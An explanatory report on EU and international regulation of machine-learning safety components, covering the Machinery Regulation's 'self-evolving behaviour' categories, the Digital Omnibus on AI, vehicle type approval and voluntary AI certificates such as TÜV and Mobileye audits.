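The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* describes the six categories in Part A as having a higher risk factor. Two of them concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other is machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body assesses only those systems. The notified body can examine a specimen, approve the maker's quality system or check each machine individually. The regulation sets no maximum miss rate for a network.

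### Does a frozen network count?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning in the customer's factory clearly qualifies, but developers freeze nearly all networks before sale, and people disagree about whether frozen networks qualify.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and compliance services, argues that they do. It says a network is hard to predict because its behaviour came from training, even if the training ended before the sale. Its example is a frozen network that detects anomalies in manufacturing equipment and responds to patterns that were not in its training data. If Intertek is right, nearly every trained person detector with a safety function belongs in Part A.

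The example is not very convincing, because a conventional program also handles inputs that its programmers never saw. Intertek refers to expert interpretations without naming any, and it would gain business if its reading were widely accepted.

The law's wording suggests that "self-evolving" refers to machinery that keeps learning after it is sold, not to a frozen network. In ordinary English, something self-evolving changes by itself, and a frozen network does not change. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, describe machinery that "can learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous. Makers must also assess risks that might arise during the product's life from "an intended evolution of its behaviour". The same recital mentions future software updates separately,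 so a new version that the maker trains and installs later is probably an update, not self-evolution. Another provision forbids dangerous changes to rules that the machine generates, including while it is learning.

The criteria for Part A give the broad reading some support. A category belongs there if it presents a serious risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. Both are true of a person detector with a frozen model. The narrow reading also leaves the two machine-learning categories almost empty for now, since few products continue learning in use, but legislators may have wanted a rule in place before such products become common. On balance, the narrow reading fits the text better, though a cautious manufacturer would plan for the broad one.

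The Commission has not settled the question. Guidance on AI was still pending in April 2026, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A group of editors is writing a guide to the regulation. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page by the compliance software maker IBF Solutions, reports that four chapters of the editors' guide came out in October and that the expert group approved them on 5 November. One chapter covers parts of the requirements for control systems, but not the provision on learning. The editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions.

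Even the finished guide will not be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text, not the guide.

### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters less for a camera that its maker sells separately to protect people, because devices that detect people for protection are in Part B anyway. The maker can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover everything relevant, including the AI, and such standards don't exist yet.

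The dispute matters more if the builder of the factory machine trains a network and builds it into the machine. The European Union defines a safety component as something sold independently, so the built-in camera apparently falls outside Part B. A machine that carries pallets is not in Annex I either. The same network can therefore need quite different assessments:

| Product | If frozen networks do not count | If frozen networks count |
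|---|---|---|
| Person-detecting camera, sold separately | Notified body, until harmonised standards cover the AI | Always a notified body |
| The same camera and network, built in by the maker of a pallet carrier | The maker alone | Notified body for the camera system |
| Either product with a network that keeps learning | Always a notified body | Always a notified body |

The builder in the second row could avoid outside assessment just by not selling the camera to anyone else. That odd result is a reason to prefer the broad reading as policy, even if the text does not support it well.

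Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving also affects what a machine has to record. All machines must keep a log of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. After an accident, this data might show whether the network missed a person or the brakes failed. If frozen networks don't count, makers of machines that use them need not record it. Even where recording is compulsory, the data is only for proving conformity to a national authority that asks for it, so this provision gives an injured worker no access.

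Makers with a certificate under the old directive can keep using the certificate until it expires. If their product also falls under new requirements on AI or cybersecurity, they can get a supplementary certificate covering only those points, according to the European Commission. The Commission was checking about 670 older standards against the regulation. It plans to add restrictions to standards that don't cover the new requirements, so following a familiar standard may no longer be enough for a networked machine.

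Customers who retrain a network themselves may be legally required to carry out a new conformity assessment. This requirement applies to anyone who makes a substantial modification. A change counts as one if the maker did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it calls for new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system. For example, a factory that retrains its machine's camera on its own images could need a new assessment if the new network misses more people and the machine then needs a scanner.

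### Machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, has its own requirements for high-risk AI systems. Some safety components in machines were due to come under both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, little of the act applies beyond the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, a provision on testing in real conditions, and the final articles, most of which amend other laws. The omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

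In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. It does this through delegated acts, which are changes to a law that the Commission can make itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They have to apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
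- the maker's quality management
- keeping the logs that the system generates
- monitoring the product after sale
- reporting serious incidents.

The data requirements may be the most useful ones for a person detector. A maker who has to check whether the training images represent the people at the customer's site is more likely to notice that the images include no construction workers.

Until the Commission lists harmonised standards on AI for machinery, makers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. A high-risk system that complies with them counts as meeting the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. This may not help much at first, because the AI Act's standards are late too, and the European Union gives that delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The existing requirements for control systems apply from January 2027 in any case. For example, hardware faults and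 errors in the control logic must not lead to dangerous situations.

The delegated acts will cover only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. As the European Trade Union Confederation points out in Social Europe, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product is subject to outside assessment. The dispute about frozen networks therefore also affects whether the delegated acts apply. On the narrow reading, the pallet carrier with its own built-in network could be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new rules on data.

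### One assessment or two

The argument for the move is that makers should not have to prove the same thing twice. Without it, someone who builds an anti-collision system into a machine might have had to assess the AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising obligations, not eliminating them, and says the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

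The trade unions reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and they have a point. The omnibus names three articles that let makers combine the AI assessment with their existing risk and quality management. For products that stay in Section A, it also lets the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where the product law is at least as strict. Legislators could have used this milder remedy for machinery.

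The unions also object to what they call a two-year limbo. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. But the omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for all such products from August 2027 to August 2028, so they would not have protected this colleague before then either. The unions' article also goes too far when it says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because the regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour include one on recording decisions.

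The better objection is that the Commission may be late or may weaken the requirements. Under Section A, the AI Act's rules would have taken effect automatically on 2 August 2028, whereas under Section B makers have no new AI requirements until the Commission writes them. Standards cannot replace those requirements because, as the unions say, they can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

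The unions also warn against a narrower definition of "safety component". The new definition covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and also one whose failure endangers them. Automatic braking on a forklift is clearly meant to reduce such risks. However, the maker decides the purpose, and an AI system intended solely to assist users does not have a safety function. Several makers already sell AI cameras as assistance systems, so one might try to use this exception, though it would be hard to defend for a camera that exists to warn drivers about people.

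### Type approval and self-certification

In Europe, a national authority must approve a new vehicle type before the carmaker can sell it. A technical service first tests sample vehicles against a long list of rules, many of them from the United Nations. The carmaker then certifies that each car matches the approved type, and the authority checks that production stays consistent.

In the United States, the carmaker certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, and no authority approves the car in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy and test cars, and can order a recall if they violate a standard or have a safety defect.

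Neither system makes ISO 26262 or any ASIL compulsory. The UN rule for emergency braking requires carmakers to explain their safety concept and analyse how the braking system behaves when something fails, but they may use a fault tree, an FMEA or any similar method. Most will submit their ISO 26262 work because they have already done it. The UN rule for automated lane keeping comes closer to requiring the standard, because assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in the forerunner of ISO 21448. They will probably ask a carmaker that did not follow ISO 26262 to explain why.

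American law tests how the car performs. Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System* gives the main requirements of the federal standard for automatic braking. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians at any time of day and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Under ISO 26262, engineers may rate a missed pedestrian QM if a driver is responsible, so the law sets a requirement here that the integrity level does not. But passing the tests shows little about rare misses. By the 3/n bound, even 100 successful runs on a test track would only support the claim that the miss rate is at most 3 per cent in conditions like those tested.

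The UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, has been in force since January 2021. It covers motorway systems that let the driver look away from the road, at first at up to 60 km/h and since January 2023 at up to 130 km/h. BMW's traffic-jam system needed approval under it. The approval authority tests the car and audits how the carmaker manages safety. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit, tests and monitoring on the road. They planned a vote on it for June 2026 and prepared a parallel text for countries where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

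The AI Act has listed cars under Section B from the start, so its high-risk requirements apply to them only through changes to the approval rules. DIN expected delegated acts for cars and aircraft between 2025 and 2027.

### What certificates attest

Makers also buy certificates that no law requires, often because customers want them. A certificate may cover a development process, a single part or a complete function, and advertisements do not always make clear which.

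On 22 October 2026, Mobileye, which makes camera-based driver-assistance systems, received a certificate from the German testing company TÜV SÜD that its development process for automatic emergency braking complies with ISO 21448. According to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), the audit covered how the company identifies, assesses and reduces risks, including those from the limits of sensors and perception. Mobileye's chief safety officer mentions reproducible processes, systematic risk assessment and clear responsibilities. The article includes no miss rate, and it includes no ASIL because ISO 21448 does not assign them.

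Such an audit is worth having because a company that searches systematically for triggering conditions will probably find more of them than one that doesn't. However, a process certificate is weaker evidence for a trained network than for hand-written software, because engineers have much less experience with trained networks.

TÜV SÜD also recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 vehicles in March 2026. Mobileye describes this as an independent assessment of its safety governance. AutoTechInsight's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* reports that the audit used the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The audit may therefore help with a later type approval, but it concerns how the company is organised, and an authority still has to examine the vehicle.

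Other certificates cover a part, such as an operating system, the software that shares a computer's memory and processor time among programs. I-Connect007's *Elektrobit, Mobileye Announce Collaboration for Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* reports that TÜV Nord positively assessed one operating system, EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, for ASIL B and SIL 2 as a "safety element out of context". This term means that the supplier developed the software without knowing which car would use it, so the carmaker has to check the supplier's assumptions, as with a certified processor.

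*Elektrobit and Mobileye Collaborate on Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* (Shiraguppi, 2026) reports that the operating system is to run in Mobileye Drive, a Level 4 driving system. If braking for pedestrians is rated ASIL D in that system, an ASIL B operating system cannot support the requirement alone. The engineers would need a second, independent channel or another way to protect the function.

The closest thing to a certificate for a complete function is a type approval or a notified body's examination of a protective device. In both cases the assessor examines the product that will protect people, but with a limited number of tests.

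### The TÜV programme for AI

The German TÜV organisations will start regular operation of a joint certification programme for AI in 2027. The TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, the association's announcement, says companies can use it to prove which quality and safety requirements their AI systems meet in a particular use. They can choose among three modules, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes:

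| Module | What the assessors do |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Check basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk |
| AI Risk Coverage | Assess the risks of a particular use, and check on paper and on site how the provider limits them |
| AI Assurance | Also test selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs |

Only the last module includes tests of the system's properties. A buyer who hears that a camera has "TÜV certification for AI" should therefore ask which module it passed and which properties the assessors tested. None of the three modules is a PL or an ASIL. The pilot partners were a software company, a police force and a care service, so the programme has no published trial on a machine's safety function yet.

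Demand for such certificates seems to be high. In a survey of 1,009 people for the TÜV association, 73 per cent considered voluntary certification important, and only 6 per cent trusted makers most to test the safety of their own AI. The association's members sell the tests, but the wish for an outside opinion is reasonable. However, people may overestimate what a certificate covers, and Hesse points out that it is not a general guarantee of error-free AI.

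TÜV SÜD has a separate mark for low-risk AI, and driverless transport vehicles in warehouses are among its first uses, according to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*. The mark is meant for AI outside the AI Act's strict requirements, but a worker who sees it on such a vehicle could easily assume that it certifies the vehicle's ability to stop for people. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) has an audit catalogue that is more closely related to safety functions. It is for AI in safety-critical applications and covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection.

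### Why an ASIL D chip does not vouch for the network

An ASIL D certificate for a processor attests that the chip detects or avoids enough of its own hardware faults and that its maker developed it with the rigour ASIL D requires. The assessors do not need to know which network will run on it. If a carmaker replaced the pedestrian detector with a network that cannot detect pedestrians, the car would no longer brake for them, but the chip would still compute correctly and its certificate would remain valid. The certificate is therefore not evidence of how well the network works.

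A better chip also makes little difference to the total risk. Suppose a driverless car in a city has to brake for a pedestrian once an hour, and its network misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The network then causes 10⁻⁴ failures to brake per hour. Improving the hardware from the ASIL B limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour to the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ reduces the total failure rate by less than 0.1 per cent. Halving the network's miss rate would reduce it by about 50 per cent.

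The carmaker still needs the certified chip, because even a network that finds every pedestrian is useless if the processor corrupts its results. With the certificate, the carmaker doesn't have to examine the processor's design again. The carmaker has to supply separate evidence for the network, such as an assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800.
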